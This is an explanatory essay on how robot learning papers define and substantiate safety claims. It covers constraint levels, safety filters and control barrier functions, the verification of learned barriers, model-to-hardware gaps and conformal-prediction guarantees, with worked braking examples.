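# How robot learning research reports and substantiates its safety claims

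## What does a paper claim when it calls a learned robot safe?

In robot learning, engineers obtain a robot's behaviour from data, or from trial and error, instead of writing it by hand. The result is a learned policy, a rule that turns the robot's sensor readings into actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network. Engineers test it by running it on a physical robot or in simulation. Each run from a starting condition to an end point is a trial, which many papers call a "rollout". The success rate is the share of trials that meet a paper's criterion for completing the task.

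Many papers call their policies safe, but the word has no fixed meaning in the field. One paper uses it for a theorem about a set of equations, and another for a low average number of collisions in a simulator. A reader who treats these as the same claim will misjudge at least one of them.

### Hand-designed controllers and learned policies

An oven is about the simplest machine that needs a controller, and El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, works through one. The model is Newton's law of cooling: the temperature closes the gap to a resting value at a rate proportional to the gap. The heater moves that resting value anywhere between T_off (heater off) and T_on (heater at full power). The controller sets the power to (T_desired − T_off) / (T_on − T_off), which makes the desired temperature the resting one. Solving the equation gives the temperature at any time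 t:

T(t) = T_desired + (T(0) − T_desired) · e^(−kt)

where k is a positive constant of the oven. With a target of 200°F, an oven that starts cold climbs towards 200 and never passes it. The engineer knows this for every starting temperature, including those nobody has tried, because the equation covers them all. The real oven will behave this way only as far as the equation describes it. A heater stronger than its data sheet would settle somewhere else.

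A learned policy has no such equation. Engineers give a network recorded demonstrations, or let it try actions and reward the useful ones, and adjust its parameters until its outputs score well. This procedure does not specify what the network should output for sensor readings unlike those in the data.

Changing the test conditions can sharply reduce the success of vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output robot actions. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) collects several measurements on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 95.3 percent of trials under standard conditions but in 16.8 percent once testers disturbed the camera. In another test, success fell from above 90 percent to zero when objects, starting states, instructions and surroundings varied.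 Some models produced the same motions even when their inputs changed, which suggests that they had memorised sequences. The scores measure task success rather than accidents, but an arm that repeats a memorised motion in a rearranged scene may well hit something, and a benchmark run under standard conditions cannot show how often that would happen.

Testing "outside the training data" also requires knowing what the training data were. When a policy builds on a model trained on internet-scale text and images, the robot's developers rarely have access to those data. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) ask in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* what it would even mean for a situation to lie outside the distribution of the internet.

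### Success is not safety, and training is not use

An unsafe event is anything a paper counts against safety, such as a collision, a fall or excess force. How often these events occur is measured separately from the success rate. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot that picks up a bag of chips but grips it so hard that it crushes them. A scorer who checks only whether the bag left the table records a success. Gao and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning earned high returns in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with explicit safety costs, while violating the safety limits. A robot can also avoid unsafe events without completing its task, for example by never leaving its charging dock, so a count of unsafe events means little without the success rate.

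Safety can also refer to different stages of a policy's training and use. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trying actions with unknown consequences, so the robot can cause damage while the policy is still poor. Because of this danger and the large number of attempts the method needs, developers often train in simulation. The policy may then behave differently on the physical robot, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap.

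*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which three versions of one learning algorithm learned to balance a simulated pole on a cart, with a limit on how far the cart could travel. Each version trained for more than nine hours of simulated time. Two versions took the limit into account during training and one did not. All three reached the same performance, but the two constraint-aware versions crossed the limit far less often during training. "Safe learning" is a fair description of that result, but it covers only the training period, and someone who installs the finished policy wants to know how safe it will be over years of use.

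### Two traditions and the filter between them

Researchers have approached the problem from two directions. One is control theory, which starts from a model of the robot. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition of safety used in this field. The designer writes down how the robot's state (its position, speed and so on) changes under each control input, and chooses a constraint set, the states in which the robot has to remain. All other states form the failure set. A safe set is a region inside the constraint set where, from every state, some admissible control can keep the robot in that region forever.

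A robot can be within its position limit but already moving too fast to stop before the edge. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, because actions that break no constraint now can lead to states from which no later action avoids failure.

Reinforcement learning usually starts without a model and learns by maximising a reward. According to *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), most existing methods handle safety as either a penalty or a budget. A common form is the constrained Markov decision process, which maximises reward while keeping the expected cost of unsafe events under a budget. Brunke and colleagues write that reinforcement learning adapts to systems nobody has modelled, but mostly gives up the guarantees that control theory can use a model to provide for known operating conditions.

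A safety filter combines the two. It sits between a policy and the motors, checks each proposed action, and replaces any that would take the robot out of the safe set. Wang and colleagues divide it into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the robot inside the safe set, and an intervention scheme that determines how the filter overrides the learned policy. Some filters let the learned policy act until the robot reaches the boundary of the safe set, then switch to the fallback. Others, including those built on control barrier functions (functions of the robot's state that certify a safe set), compute the permissible action closest to the proposed one at every cycle. The guarantee holds only if the robot starts inside the safe set and the filter rejects every action that fails the check.

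When a learned policy runs with a safety filter, "safe" describes the combined system rather than the policy alone. Brunke and colleagues tested a mediocre learned controller on the cart-pole task, and it stayed within the limits only when paired with a filter. A paper could report this as "safe reinforcement learning" even though the learned controller itself remained unsafe, so Gao and colleagues are right to ask that authors attribute violations separately to the policy and to its safeguards.

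### Soft, probabilistic and hard constraints

The 2021 review also sorted the literature of its day by how firmly a method holds to a constraint. Brunke and colleagues write each constraint as a function c of the robot's state, its control input and random disturbance, arranged so that c ≤ 0 means the robot is within the limit. They then distinguish three levels:

- A hard constraint guarantees c ≤ 0 at every time step.
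- A probabilistic constraint guarantees P(c ≤ 0) ≥ p at every time step, for a stated p between 0 and 1.
- A soft constraint encourages compliance. The method may tolerate c ≤ ε and charge a penalty for any ε above zero, or it may keep the expected total of c over a run below a threshold d.

These levels differ more than their names suggest. A soft budget limits an average, so a policy can meet it and still fail badly on individual runs. The probabilistic level applies p to each time step, so the chance of a violation grows with the length of the run. If p is 0.99 and violations are independent across steps, the probability of completing a 100-step run without a violation is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, not 99 percent.

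Reinforcement learning researchers have since drawn finer distinctions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways to formulate a safety constraint, from a cap on average cost to a condition that must hold with probability one at every step. Researchers can call their work safe reinforcement learning if it uses any of the seven.

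A high level also doesn't mean that a method was thoroughly tested, because the level describes the form of the safety promise, not how closely anyone has checked it on a machine. In the 2021 review, methods that learn a robot's uncertain dynamics typically reached the probabilistic or hard level but were tested mostly on abstract numerical examples. Work that encouraged safety in reinforcement learning reached only the soft level and relied mostly on simulation. Filters and other certification methods had the largest share of experiments on real robots, though most of that work was also simulated. These proportions may have changed in the five years since.

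### The parts of a complete claim

Gao and colleagues ask that safety claims come with clearly defined hazards, a statement of who or what may override the robot, and evidence that covers the relevant conditions. Safety claims are easier to compare across papers when split into five parts: the unsafe event, the conditions covered, the time horizon, the kind of evidence and the stated confidence.

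A paper that calls a robot safe needs to define the unsafe event clearly enough that a second observer could identify it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) clearly defines a violation as a simulated robot crossing the square wall around it. Even a single temperature limit can be defined in more than one way. El Mabsout considers two rules for an oven. The first requires that the temperature never reach 400°F. The second lets it pass 400°F if it drops back within one second and stays below for at least ten seconds. An oven that reaches 410°F for half a second and then stays below 400°F breaks the first rule but satisfies the second.

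The conditions are everything that held while the claim was true, including starting positions, surroundings, loads, the people nearby, whether the policy was still learning and whether a filter was running. They also include interventions, in which a person or an outside system stopped, corrected or rescued the robot during a trial. These matter because an operator can keep the collision count at zero by stopping the robot in time. The time horizon is the period the claim covers, which may be one step, one trial or unlimited.

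Papers on robot learning support their safety claims with four kinds of evidence. A theorem derives safety from a mathematical model, and applies to the physical robot to the extent that the model matches it. A statistical bound uses a sample of observed runs to put an upper limit on the failure rate of new runs drawn in the same way. A simulation makes it easy to count unsafe events over many runs, but the counts include the effects of the model's errors. A hardware trial records what the physical robot did, but trials take time and break equipment, so few are run. Sinha and colleagues add that testing safety in the real world is itself unsafe, which is a reason to rely on the other three kinds of evidence.

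Readers can easily confuse a claim's stated confidence with its failure rate. In the claim "with 95 percent confidence, at most 5 percent of trials end in a collision," the 5 percent is a limit on how often the robot collides, while the 95 percent is how often the estimation method would produce a bound that holds. A theorem comes with a list of assumptions instead of a confidence level, and Brunke and colleagues warn that these assumptions are difficult to verify before the robot operates.

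Consider an invented sentence of a familiar type: "our policy avoids collisions safely."

| Part of the claim | What the sentence supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe event | "Collisions" | Whether a light touch counts, or a dropped load that lands on someone's foot |
| Conditions | Nothing | Which rooms, speeds and people; training or use; any filter or operator |
| Time horizon | Nothing | One step, a one-minute trial, or a working year |
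| Kind of evidence | Nothing | Theorem, statistical bound, simulation or hardware trial |
| Stated confidence | Nothing | Any number, or any list of assumptions |

If "safely" means only "without collisions", it adds nothing to a paper's claim that its robot avoids collisions. That claim doesn't cover other physical hazards or semantic ones, such as setting a blanket down on a space heater without touching anything else on the way.

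A complete version might read, "In 50 independent 60-second hardware trials in one laboratory with two people walking about, the finished policy ran without a filter or intervention and never touched a person or the furniture. At 95 percent confidence, its collision rate under these conditions is at most 5.8 percent per trial." This modest claim uses the bound that Gao and colleagues give for 50 trials without a failure. Another team could use the same five words to mean, "If the robot obeys our equations of motion, disturbances stay within the stated bound, and the robot starts in the safe set, the filtered policy keeps it out of the failure set forever." This theorem covers unlimited time but only for a robot that matches the equations, while the trials cover 50 minutes of a real robot moving around people in one room.

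## What does a mathematical proof of safety establish about a physical robot?

Like any engineering calculation, a safety theorem applies to a physical robot only as far as the robot behaves like the theorem's equations. Less obviously, a correct proof can establish very little even about the equations if it assumes the hardest part of the safety claim and nobody has checked that assumption.

### Forward invariance and the barrier inequality

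Theorems of this kind prove forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant if a robot that starts inside it never leaves. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the mathematics to the 1940s, when Nagumo found the exact conditions under which a set has this property. The version that roboticists use today starts from a model of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

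where x is the robot's state and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The term f(x) is the drift, meaning the change that occurs while the motors do nothing. The control input u is the command to the motors, and g(x) describes how that command changes the state. Real motors have limits, so u has to come from a set U of commands that they can carry out.

The designer then chooses a function h that gives every state a number. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the set C, in which the robot should stay. The function h is a control barrier function if this inequality holds at every state x in a region D that contains C:

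max over u in U of [∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u)] ≥ −α(h(x))

The gradient ∇h(x) lists how fast h changes with each part of the state. Multiplying it by the state's rate of change gives the rate at which h changes over time, so the left-hand side is the best rate that any available command can achieve. The designer picks α, the function on the right-hand side. It must be strictly increasing and equal zero at zero, and a common choice is α(h) = γh with a positive constant γ.

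Deep inside C, h is large and the inequality lets it fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks as the robot nears the edge, where h = 0 and may not fall at all. With α(h) = γh, h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−γt), the same kind of exponential as in the oven equation, and it never reaches zero. Some older formulations did not let h fall anywhere in C. That also keeps the robot inside, but a robot two metres from an obstacle could never move to within one metre of it.

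By the main theorem, if h is a control barrier function and its gradient is not zero anywhere on the edge of C, then any controller that always picks a command satisfying the inequality makes C forward invariant. The controller's output must also vary smoothly enough with the state (Lipschitz continuity) for the equations to have a single solution. Ames and colleagues also give a converse. If C is closed and bounded and some controller this smooth can keep the robot in it, then h satisfies the inequality on C. So if h fails the inequality on such a set, no controller this smooth can keep the robot in it.

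The theorem makes safety filters possible because it replaces a question about all future time with a check at each state. The filter only has to find the permitted command closest to the policy's proposal. The learned policy can be completely opaque, since the proof never refers to it. But first someone has to show that the inequality holds at every state in C with the robot's actual motors. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) stresses that h is only a candidate until this is shown.

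### A robot approaching a wall

For example, a robot might be 0.5 m from a wall and driving towards it at 1.2 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 1 m/s². If d is the distance to the wall, s the speed of approach, u the deceleration from braking and a its maximum, the model is ḋ = −s and ṡ = −u.

A robot braking from speed s at a constant rate a travels s²/(2a) before it stops. Here that is 1.44/2 = 0.72 m, but the wall is only 0.5 m away. Even with full braking, the robot hits the wall after about half a second, still moving at 0.66 m/s.

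The obvious function for avoiding a wall, h = d, counts this state as safe because h is 0.5, which is above zero, even though a collision is certain. The function's rate of change is −s, which does not contain u, so no command can affect it at that instant. It fails the inequality at the wall, where d = 0, because the inequality there requires −s ≥ 0 and any robot still moving forward violates that.

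The correct condition compares the stopping distance with the distance available:

s²/(2a) ≤ d, or equivalently s ≤ √(2ad)

At 0.5 m from the wall, the speed limit is therefore 1.0 m/s. This limit becomes a barrier function if h = d − s²/(2a) while the robot approaches and h = d otherwise. For the robot at 1.2 m/s, h is now −0.22, because it needs 22 cm more than it has to stop. During an approach, the rate of change is ḣ = −s + su/a. Full braking (u = a) makes ḣ zero, which is at least −α(h) wherever h ≥ 0. While the robot stands still or backs away, h = d and cannot decrease. The inequality therefore holds throughout C, and a robot that starts within the speed limit can stay within it forever.

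Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, call states like the original one irrecoverable. A barrier function has to exclude these states as well as collisions.

Few robots are simple enough to derive an exact braking curve for, so engineers often use a more general method, the high-order barrier function. For the wall, it first limits the speed to s ≤ γd and then applies the barrier inequality to that limit. With the same γ in both places, the robot must be able to brake at u ≥ 2γs − γ²d. At a given speed, the required braking is greatest at the limit s = γd, where it equals γs. With a top speed of 1.2 m/s and brakes of 1 m/s², γ can be at most 0.83. This limits the robot to 0.42 m/s at half a metre from the wall, although it could stop in time from 1.0 m/s. A larger γ would permit more speed but sometimes require harder braking than the robot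 can produce. Kim describes the same trade-off for α in general.

### Safety assumed, then concluded

Kim's tutorial is mostly about papers that never verify the barrier inequality. It starts with a deliberately empty theorem: if some controller keeps the robot in C from every starting state in C, then C is forward invariant under that controller. The proof is one line long, and the theorem would apply equally to a robot that is touching a wall and moving into it at the speed of light, with brakes of 1 m/s². Nobody publishes the argument in this form. But Kim argues that a paper makes the same argument with more notation when it picks h from the geometry of the scene and cites the barrier theorem without verifying the inequality.

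The most serious omission is the limit on how much force the motors can deliver. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) point out in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* that if the motors could deliver any force, h would always satisfy the inequality, provided the command affects h at every state. A proof that leaves out the motor limits can therefore accept almost any h, including one that describes a set the real robot cannot stay in. Ames and colleagues also leave these limits out of their basic filter, although they treat them separately.

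A filter can also fail when no available command satisfies the inequality, because its optimisation then has no solution and the controller is undefined. Writing safety as a hard constraint does not prevent this. Ruling it out requires a proof that a solution will exist at every future step, a property called recursive feasibility. Penalising violations of the barrier inequality during training is weaker still, because the penalty is only a soft constraint. Kim calls policies trained this way "safety-informed".

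The last target is a mismatch between theory and experiment. A paper states its theorem for the general model ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, proposes the distance to an obstacle as h, builds a filter and concludes that the system is safe. The experiments, however, use a robot modelled without inertia. The drift f(x) is then zero and the command sets the velocity directly, so the robot can stop instantly. It is safe around fixed obstacles whenever it stands still, so the distance function that failed at the wall works here. Many robot arms are modelled this way because a fast inner controller tracks the commanded joint velocities, and the model can be reasonable for a slow arm. But an experiment on such an arm can't support a theorem about machines that need room to brake.

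Kim tested this in a simulated 10 m by 10 m room with ten round obstacles, running 100 randomised trials per setting. Each robot used either a barrier filter or a naive rule that forbids only collisions predicted one or two time steps ahead. A point robot and a three-joint arm, both modelled without inertia, had no collisions with either method. When the point robot was modelled with inertia, it collided in 87 to 93 percent of trials under the naive rule. The optimiser found a solution throughout those trials, so checking only for solver errors would not have revealed the problem.

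With a barrier filter, how often the robot with inertia collided depended on the tuning. The table gives the percentage of trials with a collision for a robot that can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s². The gain is the constant γ in the high-order recipe.

| Gain | Top speed 1 m/s | Top speed 3 m/s | Top speed 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 33 | 30 |
| 4 | 17 | 68 | 60 |
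| 5 | 50 | 82 | 74 |

Every robot in the table has "a control barrier function" in the loose sense, yet the collision rate ranges from 0 to 82 percent. A paper that names the method without giving the gain, the speed limit and the actuation limit leaves out the settings that determined the collision rate. Kim notes that 100 trials without a collision do not prove that a setting is valid, although a single collision proves that it is invalid.

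A second study, by Kim, tested a learned policy in a crowd of 20 moving obstacles, where standing still can be unsafe even for a robot without inertia. Over 500 simulated episodes, the ordinary policy collided in 97 and a policy trained with a barrier-based reward collided in 78. Adding a filter to the ordinary policy reduced the count to 54, and using the filter with the barrier-based reward reduced it to 49. The filter helped more than the reward, but even with this theorem-backed component, the robot still collided in about one in ten episodes. Kim's explanation is that constraints from several obstacles can conflict when the robot's commands are bounded, and that the filter acts only at intervals.

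The tutorial ends its argument with three practices for authors:

- State the set C, the region in which the claim holds, and whether the claim covers continuous time or only the moments when the controller acts.
- Call a function a candidate until someone has verified it, and don't cite the barrier theorem for a candidate.
- Show, by argument or computation, that a permitted command exists throughout that region under the real input limits.

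A referee could check these modest requirements in an afternoon. Kim does not count the papers that fail to meet them, so the tutorial shows how the error works but not how common it is.

### Computing a barrier, or learning one

For small systems, engineers can compute the largest possible safe set directly using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. This method models safety as a game in which a controller tries to keep the robot away from failure while an adversary of bounded strength pushes it towards failure. Solving the game gives the safety margin for each state when both sides play optimally. The states with a non-negative margin form the safe set. In the wall example, with no adversary, the boundary of this set is the braking curve derived above.

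Finding h is difficult because it takes so much computation. The classical method covers the state space with a grid. At 100 points per dimension, the wall problem's two dimensions need 10,000 points, and a drone with three position and three velocity coordinates needs a trillion. Sum-of-squares programming, the main alternative, searches for h among polynomials. It works only when the robot's equations are polynomial, and it also scales poorly.

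Researchers are therefore interested in training neural networks to serve as h. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys these methods and gives the example of a spacecraft that has to stay near a target without getting too close. The programmers draw 100,000 random states and label each one safe or unsafe. A network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons outputs a value of h for each state. The training loss penalises a wrong sign at a labelled state, and any state where the filter would have to relax the barrier inequality to find a command. Training adjusts the network to push the total penalty towards zero.

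Even a loss of exactly zero would show only that the conditions hold at the sampled states. The theorem needs them to hold everywhere. If they fail in even a small region, the barrier does not guarantee safety for a robot that reaches that region.

Tan and colleagues measured how often learned barriers meet the required conditions. They trained networks to balance a pole on a simulated cart, with a reward for every step that avoided an unsafe state, and turned the resulting estimates of future reward into candidate barriers. A plain network's policy scored 493 on average, close to the maximum of 500, but the barrier conditions held at only 48 percent of sampled states. A version with bounded outputs scored only slightly higher, at 500, but its conditions held at 75 percent. They also measured coverage, the share of states that a barrier counts as safe, because a function that counts every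 state as unsafe satisfies the conditions but is useless.

To close the holes, researchers pair the training program with a verifier. It searches the whole state space for a counterexample, a state where h has the wrong sign or where no available command satisfies the inequality. One common tool is an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values of the variables can satisfy a set of formulas. If the verifier finds a counterexample, that state goes into the training data and training resumes. If it shows that none exists, the candidate is a proven barrier function for the model.

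In 2022 this loop worked only for tiny networks, because the computation needed for verification typically grew exponentially with the number of neurons. Dawson and colleagues cite demonstrations with 16 neurons for one type of solver and up to 30 for another, and knew of no effective method beyond about 100. The network in their own spacecraft example had 512 hidden neurons. An option that takes less computation is to check a grid of states and use a limit on how fast the conditions can change to cover the gaps between them, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Another is to give a statistical statement instead of a proof.

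### How far verification reaches in 2026

Much larger networks can now be verified. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into small cells and computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network and its gradient within each cell. If the bounds are too loose to settle the inequality, the program splits the cell in two and tries again. This method verified a network with 512 hidden neurons in 145 seconds on an old consumer graphics card, while the SMT solver dReal ran out of time. On a smaller network, the method took 1.7 seconds and dReal took more than ten minutes. The method also handles limits on the control input, which addresses Kim's main complaint.

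The number of state variables remains a problem. The six benchmarks had two to four each, and the slowest required 36 minutes and about three million cells, although its network had only 128 hidden neurons.

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, handle systems with up to nine variables by building verification into training. Their loss function measures violations over whole regions instead of sampled points, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. The method succeeded on all 13 benchmarks from each of ten random starts. On one problem with eight variables, it took a second on average, while the established tool FOSSIL took 48 seconds and succeeded in eight runs out of ten. However, the networks were very small, with at most ten neurons per layer in the tests of network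 design. The system equations also contain no control input, so any controller must already be part of them.

The number of variables hardly limits safety certification for monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any part of the next state. In a monotone traffic network, for example, more cars on a road now never means fewer cars later. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Its method requires that the system be monotone and that increasing the variables of an unsafe state never make it safe. The program can then check the extreme cases at the boundaries of cells and skip their interiors.

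A wall meets the second requirement because everything beyond it is off limits, but a pillar in the middle of a room does not, because the floor behind it is safe. The paper's response to the first requirement is that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. However, the large systems certified in the paper are not robots, and the benchmarks it lists are traffic, oscillators, power systems, population dynamics and ribosome flow.

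| Source | How far verification got | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Dawson and colleagues, 2022 | Networks of up to about 30 neurons with SMT solvers | Cost typically exponential in the number of neurons |
| Vertovec and colleagues, 2025 | A network with 512 hidden neurons | Two to four state variables |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues, 2026 | Nine state variables | Very small networks, no control input |
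| Alavi and colleagues, 2026 | 13,659 state variables | Monotone systems with unsafe sets of one shape |

An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, a position and a velocity for each joint, not counting those for the objects around it. On this evidence, a general proof for a learned barrier on such an arm is not yet feasible, though a proof for a simplified model of the arm may be.

All these barriers certify a set of equations or a filter, but a few researchers have tried to verify the learned policy itself. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) verified a neural network that steers a simulated spacecraft. They proved both that it reaches its goal and that it avoids unsafe states on the way. They kept the networks small and split the harder problems into a chain of certificates, each covering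 part of the state space. If the proof succeeds, the policy needs no filter, but any retraining changes the policy and requires a new proof.

Safety is harder still to prove for policies that act on camera images. Checking the barrier inequality requires predicting how h will change after each command, which for an image means predicting the next image. Dawson and colleagues report a wheeled robot with a barrier learned directly from laser distance readings, which change fairly predictably as a robot moves. When someone threw an obstacle in the robot's path during a laboratory test, it went around the obstacle. Researchers had begun to use generative models to predict camera images, but did not understand how the models' errors would affect safety.

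### From the model to the machine

Once h has been completely verified, as for the wall, the theorem covers the equations, but three gaps remain between the equations and a robot on a laboratory floor. The effect of each gap is easy to calculate for a robot exactly at its limit, 0.5 m from the wall and moving toward it at 1.0 m/s.

The first gap is model error. If the floor is dusty and the brakes deliver 0.8 m/s² instead of 1, the robot needs 0.625 m to stop and hits the wall at 0.45 m/s. The second is state estimation error, because the filter relies on sensor measurements. If the sensors overstate the distance to the wall by 5 cm, the robot has only 0.45 m to stop and hits the wall at 0.32 m/s. The third is that the theorem assumes a controller that acts continuously, while a computer holds each command until the next cycle. If the robot coasts for a tenth of a second before braking, it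 loses 10 cm of stopping distance and again hits the wall at 0.45 m/s.

Control theorists have answers to much of this. Xu and colleagues proved that a barrier function tolerates some disturbance. If the disturbance shrinks to zero as the robot returns to the edge of C, C stays stable and a robot pushed outside comes back. If the disturbance persists but is small enough, the robot settles into a set slightly larger than C, whose size grows with the disturbance. Ames and colleagues consider this a practical strength of the method, since noise will sometimes push a real robot outside C.

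The result requires the barrier inequality to hold in an open region around C as well as inside it. The exact braking curve doesn't meet this condition, because a robot outside the curve is already braking as hard as it can and cannot get back inside. If the designer plans for braking of 0.8 m/s² when the robot can manage 1 m/s², the robot has some force in reserve to recover with. The designer also has to leave a gap in front of the wall, because the "slightly larger set" may otherwise include positions inside the wall.

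Researchers have also proposed methods for the other gaps. Dawson and colleagues describe a tightened barrier inequality that stays valid when the error in the state estimate has a known bound. This inequality is harder to satisfy, and in 2022 they knew of nobody who had learned such a barrier automatically. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, collect their own methods for handling disturbances, input limits, estimated states and commands held constant between cycles. Discrete-time proofs, such as the one for the spacecraft controller, include the control cycle in the model, but they cover the robot's state only at each step, not between steps.

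Where no proof is available, Dawson and colleagues suggest running an unverified barrier with a monitor that checks whether the inequality holds and switches to a fail-safe mode when it does not. This is sensible, but the fail-safe needs time to work, and the robot moving at 1.2 m/s half a metre from the wall would not have enough.

Each of these extensions replaces an assumption of perfection with a bound, and someone then has to measure the bound on the machine. For the wall this is quite practical. An engineer can time the control loop, test the brakes on the worst floor the robot will meet and compare the distance sensor with a tape measure. With braking of 0.8 m/s², a sensor error of 5 cm and a delay of 0.1 s, the condition at a measured distance of 0.5 m becomes

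0.1s + s²/1.6 ≤ 0.45

and the speed limit drops from 1.0 to 0.77 m/s. The proof is still conditional. It does not cover events that h leaves out, such as a load that slides off when the robot brakes hard. But if a robot that kept to the new limit all the way in does hit the wall, one of a short list of assumptions was false, and the engineer knows which measurements to repeat.

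## What does a statistical safety guarantee promise, and to whom?

A safety proof needs equations of motion, and nobody has good ones for an arm that folds laundry from camera images. Statistical guarantees use recorded runs instead, so they need no model of the robot and work for any learned policy, however opaque. The "95 percent" in such a guarantee is an average, though readers can easily mistake it for a claim about one particular robot.

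### From recorded runs to a threshold

Many robotics papers use conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the early 2000s. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the basic recipe:

1. Choose a score, a number that is higher the worse a run went.
2. Record the score on K calibration runs that played no part in training.
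3. Choose an acceptable failure probability ε, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (K + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. The probability that a new run's score exceeds this threshold is then at most ε.

For the robot braking in front of a wall, the score could be the number of centimetres by which it overshoots its predicted stopping point. Suppose an engineer records 19 stops and accepts a failure probability of 5 percent. Since 20 × 0.95 = 19, the threshold is the 19th smallest overshoot, which is the largest, say 6 cm. If the robot allows an extra 6 cm, its next stop has a 5 percent probability of overshooting by more than that. With only 18 stops, the threshold would have to be the 19th smallest of 18 scores, so no finite threshold can guarantee the 5 percent limit.

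The recipe's one assumption is that the runs are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to occur in any order. The new stop is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the longest. Independent runs under constant conditions are exchangeable. If the brakes wear between runs, the assumption fails because the latest stop is more likely than the others to be the longest.

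### The luck of the calibration set

The 95 percent guarantee is marginal, meaning it averages over both the new run and which calibration runs the engineer happened to record. But the engineer calibrates once and may then use the threshold for years. For those later runs, the relevant figure is the true coverage, the share of all future stops that stay within 6 cm.

To find how much this varies, replace each score with its percentile among all the stops the robot could make. If the stops are independent and ties never occur, each percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The true coverage is the percentile of the largest calibration score. It is below x only if all 19 percentiles are below x, so

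P(true coverage < x) = x^19

The fraction of future stops that stay within the threshold follows a Beta(19, 1) distribution, whose mean is 19/20, the advertised 95 percent. The probability that this fraction falls below 0.9 is 0.9^19, or about 0.135. So about 13.5 percent of engineers who follow the procedure correctly will get a threshold that more than one in ten future stops will exceed, and they can't tell this from the 19 scores alone.

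Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, note that true coverage follows a Beta distribution whenever the scores are independent and continuous. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of K scores, the distribution is Beta(k, K + 1 − k). More runs leave the average at 95 percent but make a bad calibration set less likely:

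| Calibration runs | Threshold | Average coverage | Calibration sets with true coverage below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest score | 95% | 13.5% |
| 59 | Third-largest score | 95% | 5.7% |
| 199 | Tenth-largest score | 95% | 0.4% |

An engineer can also ask for a calibration-conditional guarantee, which limits the chance of drawing a bad calibration set. An example is 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of future stops will fall within the threshold. Setting the threshold at the largest of 59 calibration scores achieves this, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. The confidence bounds that papers compute from test trials use the same arithmetic. The calibration-conditional guarantee needs about three times as many runs as the marginal one and usually gives a larger threshold. It also requires the runs to be independent, not just exchangeable. "95 percent coverage" in a paper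 could refer to either guarantee.

### One driver and a fleet

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, use conformal prediction to tune a warning system for drivers. A forecasting program predicts where nearby cars will go, and the system warns the driver if the predicted distance to one of them is too small. They calibrate the system only on unsafe situations, so the guarantee limits missed warnings to a share ε of the situations that would become unsafe without a correction.

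Luo and colleagues ask who can rely on a marginal guarantee. Most drivers will face at most one collision, so it hardly matters to them whether the system's failures cluster. It matters a great deal to a company with a large fleet, because many of its cars can fail at once under a marginal guarantee. Luo and colleagues consider this unavoidable when the test situations are correlated.

Calibration also links the cars' failures, even if the traffic situations are independent. Suppose a company calibrates on 19 unsafe situations and installs the same threshold in 10,000 cars. By the Beta calculation, there is a 13.5 percent chance that the fleet misses more than one in ten dangerous situations. The guaranteed 5 percent chance of a missed warning is an average over many such companies, each with its own calibration set. Because all of one company's cars share a single set, an unrepresentative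 calibration set affects every car it sells.

Luo and colleagues tested the system on two sets of recorded drives. They calibrated it on about 50 to 70 unsafe situations from one set and about 50 from the other. The average miss rate came within one or two percentage points of the target. On one dataset, false alarms occurred in well under 1 percent of safe situations. But the researchers pooled the recordings and reshuffled them before each of 100 splits, which made the data exchangeable by construction. The experiment therefore confirms the arithmetic, but it can't show whether future traffic will resemble the recordings.

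They describe the variation between splits as very low. At a target of 6 percent, the variance was 0.0014, a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so a miss rate of 2 or 10 percent on a single split would not be unusual. This spread is large relative to the target, though some of it comes from the small number of unsafe situations in each test set.

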